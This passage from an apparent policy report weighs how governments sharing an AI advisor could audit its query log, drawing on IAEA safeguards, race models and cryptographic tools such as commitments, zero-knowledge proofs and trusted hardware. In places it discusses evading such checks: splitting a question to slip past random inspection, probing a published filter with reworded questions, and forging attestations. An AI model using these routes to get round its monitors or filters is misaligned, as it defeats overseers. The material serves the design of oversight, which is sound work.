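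If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between them divided by their enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while one ahead by 0.5 chooses 1, or complete safety. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know everything |
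|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but governments can hardly avoid knowing something about their own laboratories, so the realistic choice is between private and public knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when capability varies little and enmity is moderate, but more dangerous when capability varies a lot, because two capable teams may discover that they are close and both cut corners.

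In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when m is high. In their main example, which has high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer when m rises above about 6.

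Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of this build-up. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Americans saw how close the contest was and sped up their programme. Both cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

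An open record reveals members' questions but not the quality of their private systems, so it is not the same as public knowledge in these models. If A takes its sensitive questions elsewhere, B and C may misjudge what A has built, as the Americans did when they overestimated Soviet missiles. Sharing answers could also bring the members' capabilities closer together. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If the record helped C catch up, C might start taking risks it had avoided.

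*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.9 times as high in one version of the analysis.

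Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less robust. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, since the data didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. All participants could see their opponents' choices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding those choices would have made the race safer.

The case for openness is stronger when members are trying to stop a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, or two states, whose technology becomes more profitable and more dangerous as they develop it. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the point where a firm whose rival stood still would no longer find further development worth the risk. For example, a firm may continue if the next step would raise profits by 3 per cent and add a 2 per cent risk of disaster. If the profit gain falls to 1 per cent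 for the same risk, the firm stops, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If each side would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep going until disaster, since neither expects the other to respond in time. Faster detection usually helps, but it can do harm when the two only partly trust each other, because each may then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Even faster detection removes this problem. B and C therefore need to know quickly whether A has stopped training more powerful systems, which they could learn by inspecting its data centres without reading any of its questions.

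## How does the IAEA verify states while keeping their records confidential?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make weapons. The inspectors visit some of these governments' most sensitive sites, but don't tell other governments everything they learn. The Agency has worked this way for more than fifty years, and the founders of a joint advisor can learn as much from its failures as from its rules.

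### From the declaration to the public summary

The Agency negotiates a separate agreement with each state, based on a template, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Information passes through five stages:

1. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports what enters and leaves each area of its facilities. It also describes the facilities, but the Agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. States that accept an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, declare more, including what their uranium mines can produce and what nuclear equipment they trade, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).
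2. Inspectors take their own measurements, check items at random, and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. They may also wipe surfaces so that a laboratory can look for traces of material the state didn't declare.
3. The Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, holds the records, and only staff who need them for their work may see them. A state can ask inspectors to study an especially sensitive design on its own premises, so that no copy leaves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for requests of this kind.
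4. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, receives specific information only as far as the Agency needs to share it to do its job.
5. The public may see a summary of the material under inspection, if the Board decides to publish one and the states concerned agree.

The central check is a calculation. For each area, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

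If an area starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20, ships 30 and ends with 89, then 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. The Agency also has to state how accurate this figure is. Measurement error could account for the missing kilogram if the measurements could be off by 2 kilograms, but if they could be off by only 0.2, the state has to explain the difference.

Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out a separate procedure for breaches. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it tells the state to remedy it and informs all the Agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

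Under the template, the Board may also make this report when the Agency can't verify that no material has gone missing, though the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state therefore can't avoid a report by keeping inspectors out. A joint advisor would need the same clause, or A could hide its blockade question by refusing to let anyone read its part of the query log.

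### What the inspectors promise

Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, subject to their responsibilities to the Agency. Under the broader rule in paragraph 5 of the IAEA template, the Agency "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person any information" from its inspections, except for agreed public summaries and what the Board and relevant staff need.

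Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires "a stringent regime to ensure effective protection against disclosure", with rules for handling information, employing staff and dealing with breaches. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran that the Agency circulated, quotes the article and describes how the regime came about.

In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme even though it had a full agreement with the Agency. Governments responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, which let inspectors look for activities that a state had not declared. According to Iran's letter, the committee that drafted it assumed that stronger secrecy rules would take effect no later than the protocol, and the Board endorsed those rules in March 1997. They allow a state to have a document classified,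 and the Agency can't declassify it without that state's consent. A statement from the same year, archived by the Acronym Institute, also links the new secrecy rules to the sensitivity of the new inspections. Members of a joint advisor would probably make a similar bargain, giving inspectors more power only if stricter secrecy rules bound them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its secrecy rules in more detail. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every job in the treaty's secretariat to have a written description specifying which confidential information the holder may see. Staff must keep this information secret even after they leave. The annex also requires the head of the secretariat to investigate promptly whenever a member state alleges a breach, and to punish staff who broke the rules. The organisation that runs the treaty has a Confidentiality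 Commission to settle disputes, and Iran wants the IAEA to set up a similar one.

If B suspected that an inspector had leaked its grid survey, the duty to investigate would let B force an inquiry without first convincing the inspector's boss that something was wrong.

### Why governments give inspectors their intelligence

Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that inspectors can check all the nuclear material a state declares and still miss undeclared activity. To find such activity, they often need a tip from a government's intelligence agency. A log of queries to the joint advisor would have a similar gap, because it would not include what a member asked its own private AI system.

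Governments can be reluctant to give the IAEA tips about other states. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to expose another state's violations but fear revealing how they found out. If state B announced that state A was planning a blockade, A might work out which of its officers was talking to B. An international organisation can help if it can analyse the tip and act on it without sharing it widely.

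To test this, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from their argument, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the Agency's inspection powers also grew in the 1990s and there are few proliferation cases to compare.

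The finding suggests that a joint advisor's inspectors could act on confidential tips from members as well as read the log. B could tell them that A's navy was studying a particular strait. They could then look for A's questions about that strait among thousands of others, and ask A about any private system its navy was using. A wouldn't need to learn where the tip came from.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers shared intelligence critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for both the spies and the inspectors. Carnegie and Carson add that states with intelligence gain subtle leverage over the organisation. For example, B could supply tips about A but none about its ally C, which would lead the inspectors to read A's questions more closely than anyone else's. A would also have trouble defending itself against evidence it couldn't see. The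 inspectors could reduce both problems by treating a tip only as a reason to look and basing any accusation on what they found in the log.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules it is supposed to protect, because states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the cheats. If the inspectors announced that A had broken the rules, C might conclude that it needed a secret plan of its own. This is a reason to tell the other members about a breach in confidence, but the IAEA's experience suggests that the news would get out.

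### Leaked reports

Iran has complained about leaks since at least 2005, when it wrote that Western media always published the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. In a 2021 letter, Iran blamed the leaks on how the IAEA distributes the reports. It claimed that more than 1,000 people from all member states can open them on a restricted website, including some who have left their diplomatic posts but still have working accounts. It also objected that the reports contain too much detail, such as quantities of material in grams and how its facilities are built.

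These are one government's accusations, but reports do leak. The news agency AFP saw a confidential report on Iran in June 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. On 13 November, several news organisations quoted another confidential report dated that day. Two days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) relayed the Iranian foreign ministry's claim that American and European pressure was behind the leaks. But Western governments evidently aren't the only ones with something to gain from a leak, since the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) published what it presented as the text of the November report, which the site said it had received exclusively.

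The leaked documents were reports that the Agency had written for governments, which suggests that its confidentiality is weakest when it distributes information to members. The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, as it does for dangerous answers. An advisor's inspectors should therefore assume that anything they send to all members will become public, and leave out of a breach report anything that would be harmful if published.

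### The dispute with Iran

Iran's 2005 complaint also asked the Agency to consider the danger of armed attacks on its nuclear sites. Twenty years later, the attacks came. The report that Tabnak published gives this sequence:

- On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had broken its agreement by repeatedly failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities.
- Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors.
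- In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, replied that a state cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances.
- Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections in September. Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again. In September, 23 of the Board's 35 members voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Escalates Iran Crisis, Refers Tehran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November, the Agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and it did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted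 nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started. Being unable to verify where that uranium went is not evidence that Iran diverted it, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out.

Iranian officials accuse the Agency of leaking their secrets. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of giving sensitive information to Iran's enemies, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah. The article cites no supporting document. In June 2025, an Iranian outlet had published papers that it said showed Grossi cooperating with Israel, but JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, originally from an Israeli newspaper, found no concrete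 evidence in them.

Iran's mission in Vienna also accused Grossi of publicly revealing confidential details about the location of nuclear material and facilities, as Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi’s remarks as violation of safeguards deal* reports. The day before, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*, Grossi had said that the Isfahan plant was underground and that inspectors hadn't visited it. These remarks did disclose information about a state's facilities, so the complaint isn't absurd. But other governments could hardly judge whether inspections were working if Grossi couldn't tell them which plants his inspectors had never visited.

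The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom insist that no state may suspend its agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. But Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end, as Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports.

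Leaks alone don't seem to have ended the inspections. Iran complained about them for twenty years and still admitted inspectors, who saw the uranium stockpile as late as 10 June 2025. Access collapsed when the bombing began. Iran does connect the leaks to the bombing, because it fears that inspection results help its enemies choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. None of these reports shows that the attackers used the Agency's information, but the Agency can't prove that they didn't.

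An advisor's inspectors could end up in the same position. Suppose they read B's grid survey in March and somebody sabotages the grid in June. A may have found the weak points with its own spies, but B will still wonder whether the inspectors leaked the survey and may refuse to let them read anything more.

### An inspectorate for the query log

The members could adapt the IAEA's procedure as follows.

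| Stage | IAEA | Joint advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Each state declares its own material | The system logs every question and answer |
| Check | Inspectors measure the material | Inspectors read the log |
| Routine result | The Agency reports how much is unaccounted for | Inspectors confirm that each member kept the rules |
| Breach | The Board informs all members | Inspectors tell all members who broke which rule, and keep the text closed |
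| Public | A summary, if the states concerned agree | Yearly totals, if the members agree |

Completeness, in the first row, would be easier to check for the advisor than for a state. The IAEA has to work out whether a state's declaration is complete, whereas a log kept by the system itself would include every question the advisor received.

The founders would also have to decide who the inspectors are. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Board decides what to do. Under this rule, B could keep A's citizens away from its grid survey. With only three members, each might reject the citizens of the other two, so the founders would do better to hire inspectors from other countries.

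The IAEA's route from inspector to Board to members would be too slow for some questions. Fifteen months passed between the Board's finding against Iran and the referral to the Security Council. A could plan, carry out and end a blockade in less time. In the table, the inspectors therefore report directly to all members, but a false alarm would be more dangerous because no board would review it first.

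Suppose a warning benefits the others by 10 if A is planning a blockade, and a false accusation does 20 of harm by reducing trust. The inspectors should then report only if the probability of a plan is above two thirds. In the earlier example, A's question about shipping insurance raised that probability to only 39 per cent, so the inspectors would report only after a second question, about fuel stocks, raised it to 88 per cent. They could first give A a chance to explain, as the IAEA does with states, though for a blockade they might have to allow a day instead of months.

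B and C might not believe an accusation if they can't read the question it is based on. The IAEA's Board receives specific information as well as conclusions, yet 12 of its 35 members didn't vote to refer Iran. The inspectors could show the disputed question to one cleared official from each member. That would usually be acceptable for a blockade plan, because the other members have a right to know about it. It would be much worse if the inspectors had misread B's survey of its own grid, because the officials would see the weak points that confidentiality was supposed to protect.

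### Judging words instead of weighing uranium

The inspectors' hardest task would be deciding whether a question broke the rules. Two nuclear inspectors who weigh the same material on good scales will get nearly the same result, but people who read A's question about insurance can honestly disagree about whether A is planning a blockade or protecting its trade.

The IAEA mostly avoids judging intentions. Its template defines the aim of inspection as detecting the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". If 30 kilograms of uranium are missing, the Agency doesn't have to prove what the state wanted them for. An advisor's log would have no equivalent of missing uranium, because it would contain every question. Only the purpose of each question would be unknown, and that would be equally true of innocent questions.

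The founders could get closer to the IAEA's method by banning subjects instead of purposes. A rule against asking about weak points in another member's power grid would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors would only have to establish whose grid it was. The rule would let B survey its own grid but stop A from surveying it. A rule against asking how to close a strait would work less well, because C might need to know how a blockade works to survive one. If the rule made an exception for defence, the inspectors would again have to judge purposes.

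Random checks are also less effective on a log than on nuclear material. A state that wanted a bomb would have to divert a lot of material, which would leave one large gap or many small ones for inspectors to find. But a member may need only one answer. If inspectors read a random 5 per cent of the log, they would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular question. If A split its blockade question into 20 parts, they would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but that part might be a harmless-looking question about fuel. Inspectors would have to read nearly everything, or have software search the whole log for suspicious combinations.

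It would be dangerous to copy the IAEA rule that lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use its agreements don't prohibit. The state must tell the Agency how much it has withdrawn, but the Agency gets no classified information about the activity and can't approve or reject it. A's navy would want a similar exemption for its questions. The declared quantity of uranium at least limits what a state could be hiding, but if B and C knew only that A had exempted 40 questions, they would know almost nothing about what A had learned.

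### Inspectors who hold everyone's secrets

A nuclear inspector who turns spy can reveal a great deal about the plants on one inspection route, but an inspector with access to the advisor's whole log could reveal B's weak points, C's reserve price and A's naval plans. Every intelligence service with an interest in any of the members would try to recruit that person. If each of 30 inspectors had a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a spy each year, the chance that at least one did so would be 14 per cent in a year and 78 per cent over ten years.

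Each inspector could see only the information the job requires, an idea drawn from the chemical weapons treaty. One inspector could read questions about energy, another about finance and a third about shipping. This would limit what any inspector could leak, but it would also make it easier for a member to hide its purpose by splitting up its question. If A were planning a blockade, the energy inspector would see it ask about fuel and the finance inspector would see it ask about insurance, but neither would have reason to suspect the plan.

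Software could search across the subjects and send a human inspector only the combinations that looked suspicious, so people would read far fewer secrets. The members would then have to trust the software, and whoever maintained it could become the most valuable person for a spy to recruit. Inspectors could also read B's survey on B's own premises, as they do with sensitive reactor designs. But B would hold the only copy of the evidence, and the inspectors would need proof that B hadn't altered it.

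## Can cryptography keep a question private and still let others audit it?

Inspectors who read B's grid survey on B's premises can take away a short code, called a commitment, that will later show whether B has altered the survey. With a few more cryptographic tools, the members could even check that a question followed the rules without any inspector reading it.

### Sealing a question in a log

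To make a commitment, B runs its text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns text of any length into a code of fixed length, such as 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find two texts with the same code. If B changes a single word of its survey, the new text will no longer match the original code.

Short texts need an extra precaution. Suppose C asks the advisor whether it should accept a price of 97.42 for its bonds. A bidder who guessed the wording could compute the codes for 10,000 possible prices in well under a second and see which one matched. C therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it wants to open the commitment for others to check.

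The members also have to stop anyone from deleting or rewriting a commitment. The advisor's operator can arrange the commitments in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. If the members save the root each day and compare their copies, the operator can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. To prove that C's entry is among a million, the operator needs to send only 20 codes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one code.

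Anthropic has used public commitments since April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and describing them would have helped attackers because over 99 per cent were still unfixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of some of the reports on these flaws. They promised to release each of those reports within 135 days of notifying the people responsible for the software. They also warned that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the file could be empty.

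Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), it reveals each entry in stages. At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, it adds severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it names the software and normally publishes the full text, so that anyone can recompute the hash.

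The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash, so an outsider can be sure of a date only if they saved a copy at the time. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found other gaps about three weeks after the ledger appeared. Ten entries were still closed after the 90-day period in Anthropic's policy, though the policy allows extensions. A flaw that Anthropic had already described in public was missing, although the November dashboard includes it. The hashes could not ensure that Anthropic added every entry or opened each one on time. An advisor's members should therefore have the system log every question automatically instead of relying on each member to do it.

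### Proving that a secret question followed the rules

A commitment shows that C hasn't changed its question, but not that the rules allowed the question. To show that, C needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to him, and B claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. B tells him whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, B could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct replies, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern proofs replace the repeated questions with a calculation that anyone can check afterwards.

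Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for American courts. A judge can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data and keep the order secret, so that the suspect doesn't find out. The public then can't tell whether the police asked for more than the judge allowed. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies in 2016. In the proposed system, each party adds to a public log:

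1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends.
2. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that the order covered them.

If the police ask about a different email account from the one in the order, they can't produce a valid proof. When a link to one order would reveal too much, they can instead prove that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders. Frankle and colleagues built the proofs for this kind of matching and tested them on a 16-core computer. Each proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make and was 287 bytes long. Checking it took about a third of a second, even with 1,000 orders.

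Members of a joint advisor could use the same method to prove that a question came from someone with an unused allowance, without revealing who asked it. Proving that the question followed rules about content would be harder. The courts need to compare two email addresses, but deciding whether a question would help plan a blockade takes a language model or something similar, and the proof has to cover that model's entire calculation.

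The rule itself could be secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) shows how a government agency could prove that it followed rules the public isn't allowed to read. Secrecy would help the advisor's members because, if the filter were published, A could test different wordings until one got through. The members could instead publish a commitment to the filter, and each proof would then show that the same hidden filter had been applied to everyone. But the members would have to trust whoever wrote the filter.

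The court system was a proof of concept. In 2018 MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with individual judges. An earlier design shows why members shouldn't rely on such a system before outsiders have tried to break it. According to *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018), that design also combined a log with zero-knowledge proofs, and its first informal analysis covered only whether it would expose a dishonest authority. Later work found that anyone subject to the authority's decisions could falsely accuse it. A similar fault in the advisor's log could let B falsely accuse A.

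### Splitting the key

The members would sometimes need to read an entry, for instance after a tip from an intelligence service. The system could keep an encrypted copy of every question and answer and divide the key among the members. Suppose the group has grown to seven, and any five together can open an entry.

The key can be the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis, with each member holding one point on the line. Two points determine a straight line, so any two members can work out the key. One member alone learns nothing about it, because countless lines pass through a single point. For a threshold of five, the system uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

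Splitting the key protects it well against individual spies but less well against alliances among members. If a spy agency had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each member's share, its chance of collecting the five it needs would be below 0.02 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single custodian held the whole key. But any three members can block an opening, so A could keep its blockade question closed forever with the help of two allies. Any five could also secretly combine their shares to read C's reserve price.

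*STAR* (2019), a system for running statistical tests on encrypted data, makes secret openings harder. Its servers must work together to decrypt a result, and when they do, they record the test in a public log. The advisor's software could record openings in the same way, but five members could still avoid the log by copying their shares to another computer and combining them there.

### Hiding the question from the operator

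So far the advisor's operator can still read everything, because the advisor needs C's question to answer it. If C only wants an answer already stored in a library, it can avoid this by using private information retrieval, which lets a reader fetch a record without revealing which one.

Suppose two servers each store the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and C wants the third. C asks one server for the sum of a random selection, say the first and fourth, and gets 50. It asks the other for the sum of the same selection plus the third, and gets 80. The difference is 30. Each server receives only a random-looking selection, which doesn't reveal what C wanted unless the two selections are compared. C could look up past bond prices this way without using up its allowance on decoy questions. But a member could also read B's grid survey without B finding out, so the method is incompatible with a rule that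 B must be notified of each reading. It also retrieves only stored answers, so it can't be used for new questions.

C could encrypt a new question so that the advisor can process it without decrypting it. In a toy version, C hides the number 5 by adding a secret 37 and sends 42. The advisor's server doubles this and returns 84. C subtracts twice its secret, 74, and gets 10, which is twice 5. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation, including running a language model, but it is very slow.

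Trusted hardware is much faster. It is a processor that keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory, which the computer's owner can't normally read. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, containing a hash of the program it is running. C checks that the hash matches the version of the advisor the members approved, then sends its question encrypted so that only that processor can read it. But C has to trust the manufacturer, which could help someone forge an attestation.

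People with physical access to such processors have broken their protection, so the members have most reason to worry about whichever of them hosts the machines. If A hosts them, its engineers could try to extract C's reserve price. If each member hosted a machine for its own questions, A could forge attestations to get around the filter. The safest place is probably a neutral site where no member's staff can work on the machines alone, with seals and cameras like those the IAEA uses.

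### What proofs and encryption cost in 2026

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the complete calculation of a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text. It cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the answers to 10,000 questions a day would occupy 11 GPUs full-time and cost about $640 a day, which a group of governments could easily afford.

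The table compares this with other results.

| Model | Text covered | Proving time | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion parameters | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | 32 CPU threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) |
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | 32 CPU threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Solberg |
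| Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | One H100 GPU | Solberg, describing Anthropic's FlashProve |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. Sable's proof covers every token of a reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so it could reveal something about C's question to whoever checks it. Solberg also calculates that such proofs would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 uses, which the advisor would reach in two days. FlashProve is zero-knowledge, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. It can check every token against a looser standard, but a reply that the operator cut short would still pass, so C could lose a warning at the end of its answer without noticing.

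Proofs also require exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas models normally use rounded decimals that vary slightly between machines. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's most likely next token in 86.3 per cent of cases. Its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Hiding the model also requires more storage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services that keep their models secret, stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

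Partial checks are much faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only the values along one path through the network. However, this reveals some of the model's parameters and internal values to the checker. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies a different method to a model with 70 billion parameters, proving only a sample of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. If an operator tampered with one of 80 layers, a proof covering eight chosen at random would have a 10 per cent chance of catching the change.

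Computing on encrypted questions is further from practical use. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters, a fiftieth of Llama 4 Maverick's total, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens using one H100. *Cerium* (2025) ran the same model on encrypted prompts of that length using up to eight GPUs. Its researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions because it could process too few tokens for the usual benchmarks. C's debt tables alone would probably take thousands of tokens.

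The members could therefore run the advisor on trusted hardware and reserve zero-knowledge proofs for the filter, which can be a much smaller model.

### C's bond question from start to finish

With seven members and machines at a neutral site, the system would handle C's question as follows:

1. C's treasury writes the question, attaches its debt figures, adds a random number and posts a commitment to the log.
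2. C checks the processor's attestation and sends it the encrypted question.
3. Inside the processor, the filter reads the question and allows it, because it concerns C's own bonds. The advisor then writes its answer.
4. The processor posts a commitment to the answer and a zero-knowledge proof that the approved filter allowed the text behind C's commitment.
5. The processor stores an encrypted copy that any five members can open, and signs a statement that the copy matches the commitments. Without this check, C could put a harmless question in the copy.
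6. C receives its answer and confirms that its entry is in the log.

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| C | Its question and answer, and that the log contains both | Other members' questions |
| The other members | That C asked something at a certain time and the filter allowed it | The subject and the price |
| The host | When the processors are busy, and for how long | The text, unless it breaks the hardware |
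| Inspectors | That the proof is valid | The text, unless five members open it |
| Any five members together | The question and the answer | What C plans to do with them |
| Bidders | Nothing, unless a member leaks the log | The reserve price |

The log doesn't have to name C. Frankle and colleagues suggest signatures that show an entry came from a judge in a group without revealing which one. They do so because in a quiet district, learning that a particular judge had approved surveillance could alert a criminal gang. With seven members, such signatures would give C some anonymity, though not much in the week of its own auction.

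If the filter refused A's blockade question, the log could record the refusal without the text, and the members could vote on whether to reveal the question. But they couldn't vote on every refusal, because the filter would also stop many harmless questions.

### Totals and shared training

Members might be content with totals, such as how many questions the whole group asked about shipping, which they can calculate without revealing individual counts. A splits its count of 40 into random parts that add up to 40 and sends one part to each of several trustees. B and C do the same with their counts. Each trustee adds up the parts it receives and publishes the sum. Adding these sums gives the group's total. Frankle and colleagues tested this with 12 trustees, representing the 12 regional appeals courts. Once the trustees had their parts, they added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in less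 than 20 seconds.

Small groups get less protection from totals. If members A, B and C asked a total of 75 shipping questions and C asked 10 of them, C knows that A and B together asked 65. If B tells C its own count, C can work out A's.

Anthropic's Clio instead summarises what people use the company's AI for. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from these summaries, a model first picks out the main request in each conversation and removes personal details. The system then groups similar requests and discards groups with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or users. A model summarises each remaining group, and another grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5. *Clio* (2024) reports that these steps together provide a high level of privacy.

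Clio was built for a service with many users. A joint advisor with three members would never have more than three in any group, so a minimum of even four users would remove every summary. Discarding rare requests would also remove the one question about closing a strait that B and C most want to find. Clio's method could help the members understand how officials generally use the advisor, but it would be poor at detecting a secret plan.

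The members could also use private data to improve the advisor. Ten drug companies did something similar in the MELLODDY project, where they trained a joint model to predict how chemical compounds behave. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, each company kept its compounds on its own computers and shared only secure updates to the model's parameters. The companies thought that even calculating how similar their compounds were to one another's would reveal too much.

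*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the data contained more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. All ten companies got better models, but the gains were modest. The joint model came 4 per cent closer to perfect prediction on one measure and 2 per cent closer on another. Closing 4 per cent of the gap would raise a score of 0.7 out of 1 to about 0.71. Interest in the method has continued, and *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot by five companies that develop antibodies and similar drugs.

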